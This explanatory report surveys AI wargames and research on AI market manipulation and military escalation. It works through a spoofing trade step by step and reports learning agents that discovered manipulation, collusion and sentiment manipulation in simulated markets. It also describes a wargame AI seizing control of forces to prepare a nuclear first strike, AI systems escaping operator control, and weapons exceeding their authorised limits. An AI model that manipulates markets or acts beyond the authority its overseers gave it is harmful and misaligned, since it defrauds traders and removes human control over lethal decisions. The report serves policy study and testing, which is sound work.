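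In most games, companies moved faster than governments could regulate them, and the policies governments did adopt tended to be reactive and not very inventive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The failure to act early came from the players, who could have regulated in advance or invested in foresight but often did too little even when they tried.

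Part of that failure may come from the two-action limit. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI, and excluded games that used it from the 43. If governments did markedly better with the tree, that would suggest that earlier players had lacked ideas more than will. The comparison would be imperfect, because real AI policy also changed a great deal after 2022.

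International agreements kept emerging, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. The agreements carry some weight as evidence because no rule requires a team to sign one, although a shared way of losing gives everyone a reason to cooperate and many players arrived worried about AI. The doubts are partly explained by the rules, which let a team sign an agreement to slow down and secretly continue its research, and which make other teams use one of their two actions to check. Real companies and governments can hide research too, so it is reasonable to include this in the game, but the rules assume a level of difficulty for verification that the game cannot test.

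The facilitators call cooperation crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Whether it is depends on what happens when rivals refuse to cooperate and someone rushes to finish an advanced system. The facilitator decides that outcome in the game, so while the claim may be correct, the evidence for it has to come from research on AI safety.

The exercises also convinced the facilitators that cybersecurity is critical to how AI develops. The game's design probably contributed to this view, since cyber power is one of only three kinds of power in the game and the record form asks facilitators to rate how prominent espionage and cyber operations were. Still, this is the easiest of the findings to check, because security testers can try to find out whether an AI company can keep a capable intruder away from its most valuable models.

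Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. A crisis that arose because two secret moves conflicted is a modest discovery, since nobody at the table planned it, but a crisis that the facilitator introduced or took from the prepared list of concerns shows mainly that players react to bad news. The facilitators claim only that crises can change a game, and a few well-described examples are enough to support that.

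Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that very few companies and states have the power to steer AI. This conclusion was almost certain to come up in a game with four teams, but they argue for it mainly from real-world evidence, citing the researchers who had gathered at DeepMind by 2019 and, more recently, the cost of computing power. That is the right kind of evidence for the claim, and it doesn't depend on the game.

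Intelligence Rising's designers intended it mainly for teaching, and one of their stated aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so they had reason to make racing tempting and agreements fragile. But a pattern that the rules encourage is weak evidence about the real world, even if it recurs in many games.

The two designs compare as follows.

| | Day After AGI | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
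| **Cost** | Two hours for ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. RAND supplies a facilitator, an expert to give the briefings and a notetaker. | Between four and five hours on average, usually for eight to 12 players. The facilitator has to know enough about AI, business and international relations to rule on almost any move. |
| **Freedom of play** | Low. Players can recommend what they like, but the second turn stays the same. | High. Teams invent their own actions, can act in secret, and change what happens next. |
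| **Repeatability** | Fairly high. Each group gets much the same briefings, though the mix of players varies and RAND has adjusted the material between runs. | Low. The core rules stay the same, but the story depends on the players, the dice and the facilitator. |
| **Claims it can support** | Where a response might break down, and what these players think they would need. It cannot show what their advice would have led to. | That a chain of events is possible, and one way it could come about. It cannot show how likely the chain is, or whether a policy would work. |

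## How could an AI manipulate a stock market, and has this been rehearsed?

The market scenario at the Arizona workshop gave a single page of reasons to expect trouble. According to the Origins Project, trading was already almost entirely electronic, over networks with well-defined interfaces, and it produced data faster than people could read it. Quick reactions were valuable, so firms had a strong incentive to remove slow humans from trading decisions. The rewards were also large enough to pay for talented people and sophisticated research.

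Manipulators have the same incentives, and they already manipulated markets by hand, with methods ranging from spoofing to outright fraud. The contributors expected AI to make this worse by attacking many markets at once and changing tactics to avoid detection. They thought that, at worst, markets might stop serving their economic function. The teams had to consider which costly scenarios to expect and when, what measures might keep markets working, and how adversaries could defeat those measures. Their reading list consisted of Robert Harris's thriller *The Fear Index* and an article on the ethics of trading agents by Uday Rajan and the session's chair, Michael Wellman.

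### From finding price gaps to making them

The page did not explain how an attack would work, but Wellman had sketched an answer eight months earlier. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, described an imaginary program called Arb-Bot, which makes its money from arbitrage: when the same asset has different prices in two markets, it buys in the cheaper one and sells in the dearer one. Wellman gave it four levels of behaviour, each more aggressive than the last:

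1. It searches passively for price gaps.
2. It moves the market on purpose to widen the gaps, for example by spoofing.
3. It creates new gaps, by introducing new financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting the market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

A program that only seeks profit has no built-in reason to stop at the first level. Its trades move prices whether or not anyone intended them to, and if it learns from results, it may learn that some of those movements are profitable. The third level also requires someone to get a new instrument listed and sold. Most research since then has dealt with the second level.

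Wellman also showed why people cannot check each order. When a New York trader splits an order among several exchanges, the first part reaches an exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey. High-speed traders see it there and have about 200 microseconds to beat the remaining parts to the exchanges in Mahwah and Carteret.

### A spoof, step by step

An exchange's order book for a security lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the difference between them is the spread. Anyone who wants to buy immediately pays the best ask, and anyone who wants to sell immediately gets the best bid. Traders who can see the book often treat a long queue of buyers as a sign that the price will rise. A spoofer creates such a queue by placing buy orders it intends to cancel.

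Suppose a share is quoted at $100.00 to $100.02 (the numbers are invented), and a trading agent tries to profit by pushing the price up.

| Step | Quote (dollars) | Agent's cash (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys 2,000 shares at the ask. | 100.00 to 100.02 | −200,040 |
| It places large false buy orders just below the best bid. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own prices. | Rises to 100.06 to 100.08 | 0 |
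| It sells its 2,000 shares at the new bid. | 100.06 to 100.08 | +200,120 |
| It cancels the false orders. | Free to fall back | 0 |
| **Result** | | **+80** |

The agent buys at the ask and sells at the bid, so it pays the spread of 2 cents a share. If the quote had not moved, it would have lost 40 dollars on its 2,000 shares. Because the quote rose 6 cents, it made 4 cents a share after the spread, or 2,000 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 80 dollars. It needed a rise of more than 2 cents to make any profit. This calculation leaves out fees and any effect of the agent's own trades on the price. It also assumes that other traders are bidding for at least 2,000 shares at 100.06.

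The false orders are binding until the agent cancels them. Suppose they add up to 10,000 shares at 100.05, and a pension fund sells a large block. The block uses up the genuine bids at 100.06 and then fills the agent's orders, leaving the agent with 10,000 shares it didn't want. If the quote falls back to where it started and the agent sells them at 100.00, it loses 500 dollars, more than six times its intended profit. Even a partial fill of 1,600 shares would erase the 80-dollar profit. A spoofer therefore has to cancel quickly, which a machine can do much better than a person.

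Wellman's slides include a real example from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's record of trades by Michael Coscia. Coscia first placed a genuine order to buy 17 lots, or contracts, at 115.86, which was then the best bid. Over the next quarter of a second he added false orders to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices. Other traders sold him his 17 lots, and about 30 milliseconds later he had cancelled all the false orders. He then offered the 17 lots at 115.88, placed false orders to buy 309 lots, sold his 17, and cancelled the false orders, completing the whole cycle in 0.609 seconds.

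Unlike the agent in the example, Coscia did not pay the spread. He left his genuine orders waiting and used false ones to push other traders towards them, so he bought at the bid and sold at what had been the ask. This way, spoofing can be profitable even if the price ends up where it began. The risk is that nobody trades with the genuine order.

### Would traders keep falling for it?

Spoofing works only if other traders use the order book, and traders who are repeatedly fooled might stop using it. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) used a simulated market to test whether they would. The market had one security, 28 or 65 ordinary traders and, in some runs, one spoofer. The ordinary traders could choose among 11 strategies. Seven relied on the trader's own imperfect estimate of the security's value. The other four also used recent orders to estimate how likely an order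 at each price was to be filled.

Wang and Wellman looked for stable mixes of strategies, in which no trader could do better by switching to another strategy on the list. They ran each combination they tested 20,000 times, and repeated the search under nine sets of conditions that varied how much the security's value fluctuated and how well traders could observe it. Without a spoofer, traders who read the order book were part of the stable mix in most conditions. These traders also generally brought prices closer to the security's true value.

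The spoofer then entered a tenth of the way through each run with a false order to buy 200 units, and kept it just below the best bid. By comparison, everyone else traded one unit at a time, and each side of the order book held an average of 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. Wang and Wellman compared pairs of runs that were identical except for the spoofer. The false order raised average prices wherever some traders read the book, and raised them more in the smaller market. Traders who read the book lost more money than those who ignored it gained.

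The effect was small, however. In the smaller market, the average price rise was at most a few dozen units on a security worth about 100,000, while a typical shock to the security's value in a single time step was about 300 to 1,000. Spoofing also added little profit. Wang and Wellman's spoofer followed a simple plan of buying cheaply, waiting, and selling when the price was good, which was profitable even without spoofing. In the smaller market, the plan earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it. In the larger market, the figures were 46.3 and 50.5.

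When the traders could choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present, fewer of them used the order book. In most conditions some still did, because the information was useful even though some of it was false. This is more worrying, because it means that a market like this doesn't eliminate spoofing on its own. Wang and Wellman suggest that, instead of ignoring the book, traders could read it more carefully. In early trials, a strategy that gave more weight to recent orders was harder to fool because it took into account how often the spoofer cancelled.

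The simulation understates the risk of spoofing. Wang and Wellman assumed that the spoofer could react infinitely fast, so its false orders never filled and it could not lose money the way the agent in the earlier example lost 500 dollars. They also wrote the spoofer's strategy themselves, so the simulation doesn't show whether a machine would come up with spoofing unprompted.

### Machines that learn to manipulate

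Programs can learn manipulation automatically in simulated markets. Wellman had listed whether a program could learn it as an open question in 2016. The first attempts gave the program a lot of help. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues that gave the program a ready-made set of honest and manipulative moves, so it learned only when each was profitable. In a 2020 study by Mizuta, a program that evolved its strategy by trial and selection discovered "pump and dump", in which it bought a security, drew in traders who follow trends, and sold to them at the top.

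Tsaknaki and her colleagues gave their agent less help. In their model, buying *v* shares in one step permanently raises the price by θ*v*^δ, where θ sets the size of the effect and δ is less than 1. Selling lowers the price by the same formula. A trade that is twice as large therefore has less than twice the effect. If δ were 0.5, for instance, nine purchases of 100 shares would raise the price three times as much as a single sale of 900 shares would lower it. A trader can therefore make a profit by buying shares in many small steps and selling them all in a few large ones. However, each trade also has a temporary cost that rises with its size, so very large sales get a poor price.

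Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ at 0.1, gave the trader 21 steps, and required it to start and end with no shares. They compared two ways of finding a profitable trading pattern. One used the correct formula but had to estimate θ and the temporary cost from a limited sample of trades. The other was a learning agent that had the same amount of data but not the formula. In a moderately volatile market, the agent found profitable manipulation and outperformed the formula method. In a calm market, the estimates were so accurate that the formula method did better. In a very volatile market, neither method could find the pattern in the noise.

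This is good evidence that a program can discover how to manipulate a market without anyone describing it, but weaker evidence that a program would choose manipulation over honest trading, because the agent had no honest way to make money. It could not hold shares for the long run, and the price had no trend to predict. A fixed formula also stood in for all the other traders, so they could not learn from the agent's behavior or become suspicious of it.

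A trader can also manipulate one market to profit from investments outside it. Many contracts settle according to a benchmark, a published figure such as the LIBOR interest rate, and some benchmarks are calculated from actual trades. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a market in which one trader held outside investments tied to such a benchmark, which did not affect the many other traders. The manipulator used either simple strategies or ones it learned for itself. It did worse on its trades than it would have by trading honestly, but more than made up for this on its outside investments. The other traders lost overall, and under natural assumptions, so would anyone whose investments were on the opposite side of the benchmark.

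None of this requires a false order. Someone monitoring the exchange would see real trades by a participant who was doing badly, and would need to know about the outside investments to understand why.

### Several agents at once

Real markets will contain many learning agents that learn from one another's behaviour. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein summarises his experiments on this with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their agents use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each action in each situation and updates it after each action based on the result. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another in case that turns out better.

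In the first set of experiments, the agents had private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on that information, they reduce one another's profits, so a cartel would agree to trade less aggressively. The agents had no way to make such an agreement, yet they earned cartel-like profits when the market had either little random noise or a lot. With little noise, they learned that trading too aggressively would push the price past a threshold and trigger a period of aggressive trading by everyone. With a lot of noise, an agent that traded aggressively and had bad luck rated that strategy poorly and rarely tried it again, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, the agents did not collude.

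In the second set, agents with some ability to plan ahead learned to manipulate prices together, again without communicating. When an asset's underlying value rose, they bought enough to push the price above that value, which attracted traders who follow trends. They then sold as the price came back down. This made the market more volatile, and the trend followers lost money.

Goldstein thinks such results carry over well to real markets because the programs, unlike human volunteers, cannot distinguish a laboratory from the field. That is true of a Q-learning agent, which acts on a table of payoffs, but it is less safe to assume of a language model. The bigger difficulty is that the simulation differs from a real exchange, where the huge number of mistakes a Q-learning agent makes while learning would cost real money. The researchers also built into the simulation the trend-followers that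 the agents exploited.

In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), AI traders behaved roughly as a perfectly informed trader would, but they fell short when there were many of them. Each one's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from, so they made less money and the market became less efficient and harder to trade in. This is another reason for caution, because it suggests that a market full of learning agents might be a poor place to learn manipulation.

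### Where language models come in

Besides spoofing the order book, an AI can mislead other traders with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning trader control of a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders in a simulated market. The trader learned to increase its profit by manipulating how positive or negative its posts were. Because the language model only wrote the posts and a separate program decided what would be profitable, the experiment does not show how often a language model running its own trading account would choose to manipulate a market.

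An individual can now build such a system without a bank's resources. *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes how a scientist who studies rivers and snowmelt, and who had never traded anything, used an AI coding agent to build a platform that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. Nothing in the account suggests manipulation. But thinly traded markets were easier to move in Wang and Wellman's simulation, and many more people can put an unsupervised agent into such a market now than in 2017.

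### If nobody meant to do it

According to Wellman's slides, the US Securities and Exchange Commission defines manipulation as deliberately misleading investors by controlling or distorting a security's market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order goes through. Both definitions depend on intent.

Honest traders cancel orders all the time. Someone who really wanted 10,000 shares at 100.05 and changed their mind a second later would leave the same entries in the order book as the spoofer in the example. They differ only in intent. When the suspect is a person, investigators can look for intent in messages, in instructions to programmers, or in a pattern repeated too often to be innocent. When the suspect is a learning agent, they may find only an instruction to make money.

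Lawyers have started to take this problem seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an article on how American anti-fraud law might apply when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself, and how hard it is to prove an intent to deceive. In *Agentic AI and securities law*, Davis Polk quotes its partner Joe Hall as saying that the law of manipulation has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption.

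The size of the gap depends on what the people around the agent knew. If a trader tells an agent to spoof, existing law fits well enough. Wellman expects plenty of this in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, where he calls "supercharged manipulation" likely because people who already manipulate markets will want the latest tools. If a manager notices that an agent's profits come from an odd pattern of cancelled orders and leaves it running, a court can at least examine what the manager knew. The case is harder if nobody looked, so a rule that depends on intent gives a firm a reason not to study its own agent too closely.

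Goldstein argues that regulators may have to change their approach to collusion, since they have traditionally looked for communication or intent before acting. A rule that judged trading only by its effects would catch pension funds along with manipulators, because every large trade moves the price. Making firms responsible for testing and supervising what they deploy seems more promising, because an investigator can check whether a firm ran the tests without having to establish intent. Simulated markets like Wang and Wellman's would be a good place to run those tests.

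Supervision cannot mean a person approving each order, though. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the European Central Bank's forum that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to oversee everything an agent does. Nine years earlier, the workshop's organisers had predicted pressure to remove humans because they were slow.

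Changing how the market works would avoid the question of intent. Wellman's slides suggest an exchange that matches orders once a second and hides them until then. His main aim was to end the race for speed, but a spoofer would also find it much harder to mislead people with orders they cannot see. Wellman also proposed public versions of Arb-Bot that would search for opportunities without trading on them, as an early warning of what private programs may be finding.

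### Who has rehearsed it?

Banks and their regulators regularly hold emergency drills. The Bank of England runs a series called SIMEX for the British financial sector, and SIFMA, a trade association for the American securities industry, runs one called Quantum Dawn. Both have concentrated on cyberattacks and major outages. They offer some useful practice for a manipulation crisis, since the same people would have to contact one another and agree on what to tell the public. But they would first have to notice the manipulation, which is less obvious than an outage because orders still match and prices still appear as usual.

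In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee noted that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). This would mean that SIMEX had not included such a test either.

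The committee's main worry about trading was herding. FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* describes how many firms' systems might make similar decisions during a shock and turn it into a crisis. Herding and manipulation can both end in a crash, but herding involves no deception and nobody has to profit from it, so a test for one could easily miss the other.

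The Bank replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). It rejected the charge that it was taking a wait-and-see approach and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was working through scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and the main financial markets, to make sure its existing stress tests covered a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two scenarios of cyberattacks using new AI technology, for firms to practise with.

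One item in Breeden's letter does concern AI-driven trading. The Bank and its counterparts abroad are working on simulations to find out when trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse, and whether giving them different objectives would help. This work is close to the research described above and could be extended to manipulation. The simulations would still have no players, so they could show how the agents behave but not how a regulator would respond.

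The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has warned that advanced trading models might learn to manipulate markets, and even to cause a crisis for profit, according to techyes' *Autonomous AI could crash trading markets*. In her letter, Breeden justified not hurrying on the grounds that financial firms had not yet adopted the most advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. She added that the risks could grow quickly, and the committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

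RAND's 26 economic games used two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, with players from government, business and civil society in the United States, Europe and Asia. The main findings that RAND published from them do not cover stock-market manipulation. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They pointed out that a tax system built on wages would bring in less just as people needed more help. They also worried that a few AI companies might grow powerful enough to resist governments, and they found no good way to slow down AI at home without risking losing ground to China.

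RAND's recommendations reflect these concerns. They include monitoring the labour market in real time, preparing emergency spending that starts automatically when job losses pass a set level, and writing playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies. These are reasonable measures, and some would help in any economic emergency, but none would help an exchange decide whether to cancel an afternoon's trades.

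The Arizona session was only a debate. No public exercise since 2017 seems to have asked players to respond to an AI manipulating a market, though firms and regulators may have held one in private.

Past events suggest what such an exercise would have to test. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value and recovered almost at once. Nearly five years passed before the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and manipulation. Wang and Wellman recount that Sarao allegedly used an automated program to place orders worth about 200 million dollars, betting that the market would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. American regulators thought his orders had contributed significantly to that day's market imbalance. Later research cast doubt on whether he had caused the crash.

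Players in an exercise would have an afternoon at most to decide whether they were looking at manipulation, herding or real news, whether to stop trading, which firm to call, and whether that firm could switch off its agent without making things worse. Much of the material for such an exercise already exists. Wang and Wellman say their model can produce market data with and without spoofing, and they suggest using that data to develop detection methods. An exercise could give the same data to exchange staff and regulators without telling them whether it includes spoofing.

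## How do players get from an AI incident to the edge of war?

The war scenario at the Arizona workshop, to which Eric Horvitz, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell contributed, combined two worries. One was that militaries would compete to assess threats and respond faster than their rivals, leaving people less and less say in the decisions. The other was that AI would produce more false signals of an attack, both accidental and deliberate. The Origins Project found each worry troubling and thought the combination could be disastrous for the world.

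In the basic story, a country sees signs that an adversary is attacking or about to attack. It has very little time to respond, nobody checks the signs properly, and a large war begins. The signs may come from an error in a warning system, or a third party may have planted them to make the two countries fight, for example by faking a leader's statement. The contributors expected AI to make new military abilities available to groups with few resources, which would increase the number of possible third parties.

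Forged signals and haste multiply each other's effects. In a made-up example, suppose a country receives ten false warnings a year and its officers catch 99% of them before anyone responds. It will respond to a false warning about once in ten years. If forgeries double the number of false warnings, that becomes once in five years. If haste instead reduces the share that officers catch to 90%, it becomes once a year. If both happen, it becomes twice a year, 20 times the original rate. The real effect could be worse, because people have more reason to forge a signal if it only has to fool someone for a few seconds.

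In the Berlin games of the early 1960s, the control team's false signals rarely provoked anyone, presumably because the players had time to talk them over. The Arizona scenario describes what might happen without that time. A 2012 Pentagon directive was supposed to protect it by requiring designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The workshop's contributors could not see how the military would meet that goal while competing on speed, especially since people struggle to understand what an AI system has recognised in its sensor data.

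The workshop participants only debated these crises. In later exercises, players took charge of similar ones and moved towards war for several different reasons.

### Fear of losing an advantage

RAND ran its Cyber Surprise scenario six times in 2025, with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials playing the Principals Committee. In the scenario, described in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can write software and fix software flaws. The United States has long used such flaws to access Chinese networks, and it now starts to lose that access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to China but is not conclusive.

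Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to use the remaining access before it was gone. Others suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought that preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation.

The crisis begins when China fixes its own software, which is about as defensive as a military advance can be. But the American players have fewer options each day they wait, so cautious and aggressive players alike can conclude that they should act now. A government that expects its missiles to be destroyed before launch faces the same pressure to act early.

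RAND wrote the vanishing access into the scenario, so the players' worry about it is unsurprising, and sabotage may also have been one of the courses of action that RAND prepared for them to discuss. The players themselves judged that acting was worth the risk, although they had no reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. The US government could learn about the American models without spying on anyone. That information matters a good deal because a Chinese lead of two months would hardly justify the same risks as a lead of two years.

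The six runs of Two Moonshots provide better evidence of how this fear works. Players had no attack to respond to in the first two turns. In the first, they learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

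Players in all six runs faced the same two developments but disagreed about what to do. Predd and colleagues found that those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

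The scenario did not settle whether being first would matter, so any belief that it would came from the players. That belief is only associated with what they recommended, and someone who arrived distrusting China may have adopted it because it supported what they already wanted to do. Much of what players recommended was also far less drastic than war. They often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

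In Intelligence Rising, too, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). This is the third exercise in which fear of losing an advantage pushed players towards conflict. All three had the rivalry built in, but only Cyber Surprise also gave players an opportunity that was about to expire.

Tsunami is RAND's game about relations between states as AGI arrives. RAND designed it to explore uncertainties and begin to show what drives those relations, so it is better treated as a source of questions than as a fourth case.

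RAND's players in Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots advised only the American side. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, reports that James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worries that China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away if the United States became so much better at using AI that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan. Games in which Americans play only the American side can't reveal much about how China would respond to that pressure.

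### Not knowing who attacked

In Cyber Surprise, players could not tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI that its operators no longer controlled, or someone else exploiting the confusion. Identifying who was responsible was also a central problem in Robot Insurgency, as Smith and colleagues found, and in RAND's games about societal warfare.

Attribution caused trouble in three sets of exercises, but the organisers had written the difficulty into all three, so the count does not show how often a real attacker would stay hidden. Players' behaviour while they were unsure is more informative. In Cyber Surprise, their main argument for aggressive action was that China might be gaining a decisive advantage, and that argument does not depend on who launched the attacks. If leaders already have another reason to act, uncertainty about the culprit may restrain them less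 than one would hope.

If a Chinese AI system escaped control and attacked without orders, China's leaders could truthfully deny having ordered the attack. But they would also deny it if they were lying, and the evidence available to Washington would look much the same, because the attack would have come from a Chinese system either way. To be believed, China's leaders might have to show American investigators how the system worked and how it had escaped, which no military would want to do during a crisis.

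Forgeries add to the confusion, and some evidence from outside the games supports this. Keating reports that misinformation flooded social media in India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, during their brief armed conflict in 2025. According to Keating, this made it hard to get an accurate picture of the fighting and drove both sides towards more aggressive positions.

### Machines that act too fast

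The wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) put AI and autonomous systems into a conventional military crisis, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This is the most direct support from any exercise for the first half of the Arizona scenario, but it comes from a single wargame in a study that RAND calls exploratory. The game used no real autonomous weapons, so the result depended on rules or rulings about how quickly such weapons would react and what would trigger them.

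A far more dramatic case occurred in 2018 at Harvard's Red Horizon, an exercise for senior leaders in government, the military and industry. The exercise assigns up to 70 people to four teams, representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO, and gives each team a confidential briefing. Specialists operate the computer systems that represent the teams' forces. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes how negotiations were going well when the American team's monitoring system crashed.

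The crash had let AI software take control of the American forces. The software's goal was to win, so it prepared a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. When the system came back, the screen showed the paths of American missiles to their targets and a countdown from 50 seconds. Nobody could recall a missile after launch. The team's computer specialist had to find and cancel weapons around the world by hand, and finished with about five seconds left. The other three teams kept chatting and only learned of it at the final debrief.

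The Davis Center's account does not make clear whether the organisers planned the takeover or the game's software malfunctioned. The American players did not cause it in either case, so it cannot show that such a takeover is likely. Their reaction is more informative. They immediately asked whether the Russians and Chinese could see what was happening and how to signal that it was a mistake, but they had no answer ready. If one missile had been launched, the other teams would have seen an unprovoked attack during friendly talks and would have had to decide whether an American explanation was a trick.

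An AI system that is working properly can also leave the other side less time to decide how to respond. Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear proliferation at the Middlebury Institute, described an example to Keating. American forces try to hit a Chinese target with a long-range missile carrying a conventional warhead, but the launch fails. An AI system managing the battle reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That is a sensible way to destroy the target, but it could leave China seconds instead of minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

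Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has compared this danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. A "flash war" would be the military equivalent. An exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, but no one has the authority to stop both sides in a war between two great powers.

Machine speed therefore appears in only two of these exercises, once in each. The players in Red Horizon did nothing to cause it. Neither exercise clearly combined it with a false signal planted by a third party, so games with human players have left the full Arizona scenario largely untested.

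### Signals that go wrong

States in a crisis try to show each other how far they will go, and autonomous weapons give them a new way to do it. In RAND's 2020 game, players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve and commitment. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, described a similar use of autonomy in a 2019 thought experiment about the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Keating retells. President Kennedy might have programmed a system to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the American blockade. If the Soviets believed he had given up the power to stop it, they might have turned back. Cold War strategists compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out the window.

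When a driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel, the other driver can see it go and knows that it won't come back. A weapon's software setting is invisible from outside, and its owner can change it back a minute later. The signal would therefore be hard to believe, but the weapon could still fire by mistake. Players in RAND's game tried to signal this way, but the game did not show that it works. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to calm things down.

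An AI weapon can also send a signal that nobody intended. In *AI GONE AWRY*, a game from Stanford's Hoover Institution, a US aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Teams played it from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, 2024). They advise the President on how to respond and on when the fleet may use a new AI weapon. Whatever they recommend, the President uses the weapon, which misfires and causes casualties among the militia. The teams must then decide what to do next.

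Keating took part in a later version in autumn 2025, in which the players advised the Chinese president. Their AI system could coordinate a whole fleet's air and missile defences, and had been 95% accurate in tests. All the groups chose to keep a human in the loop, so a person had to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of those aboard. The United States began joint naval patrols with Taiwan and was reportedly close to a formal alliance with it.

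The organisers scripted the accident and overrode the safeguard that the players chose, so the game does not show that AI weapons are likely to cause accidents. But real weapons can also ignore the settings people choose. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, told Keating that human control has to mean, at a minimum, that a system will not exceed the authority people have given it.

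Signalling restraint can also make a crisis worse. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game in which a human team playing China backed down against a tough human-led American council, but attacked two of Taiwan's outlying islands when facing an AI-led council that had signalled it wanted to avoid confrontation. The organisers suspected that the difference in signals had influenced the attack, which they had not scripted. However, the comparison covers only two plays, and the people playing China were Americans. A machine's signal also made the crisis worse in the Hoover game, but by design.

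### When players held back

*Algorithmic Stability*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on two tabletop exercises held in early 2023, offers the most careful comparison. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised Green State, an invented country whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave them identical briefings, except that only one group was told how much AI Purple used. Without telling the players, CSIS had also fixed Purple's moves so that the crisis would get worse in every round.

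In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in how severe their choices were, and both combined several kinds of pressure while looking for ways to calm the crisis. But players who did not know about Purple's AI made more medium-strength moves (60% of their responses, against 36% in the other group), partly to test what Purple could do.

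Both groups also wanted to send more surveillance forces to the area. They knew Purple's automated warning systems might wrongly flag this as preparation for an attack, but thought the information was worth the risk.

In the second round, Purple's missiles hit military bases in the allied country and killed four of Green's advisers. The groups still gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed significantly only in how they responded in the third round, after Purple attacked Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave a way out of the conflict. Those who did not know chose heavier strikes, though still without nuclear weapons, because they thought a show of strength might end the fighting sooner.

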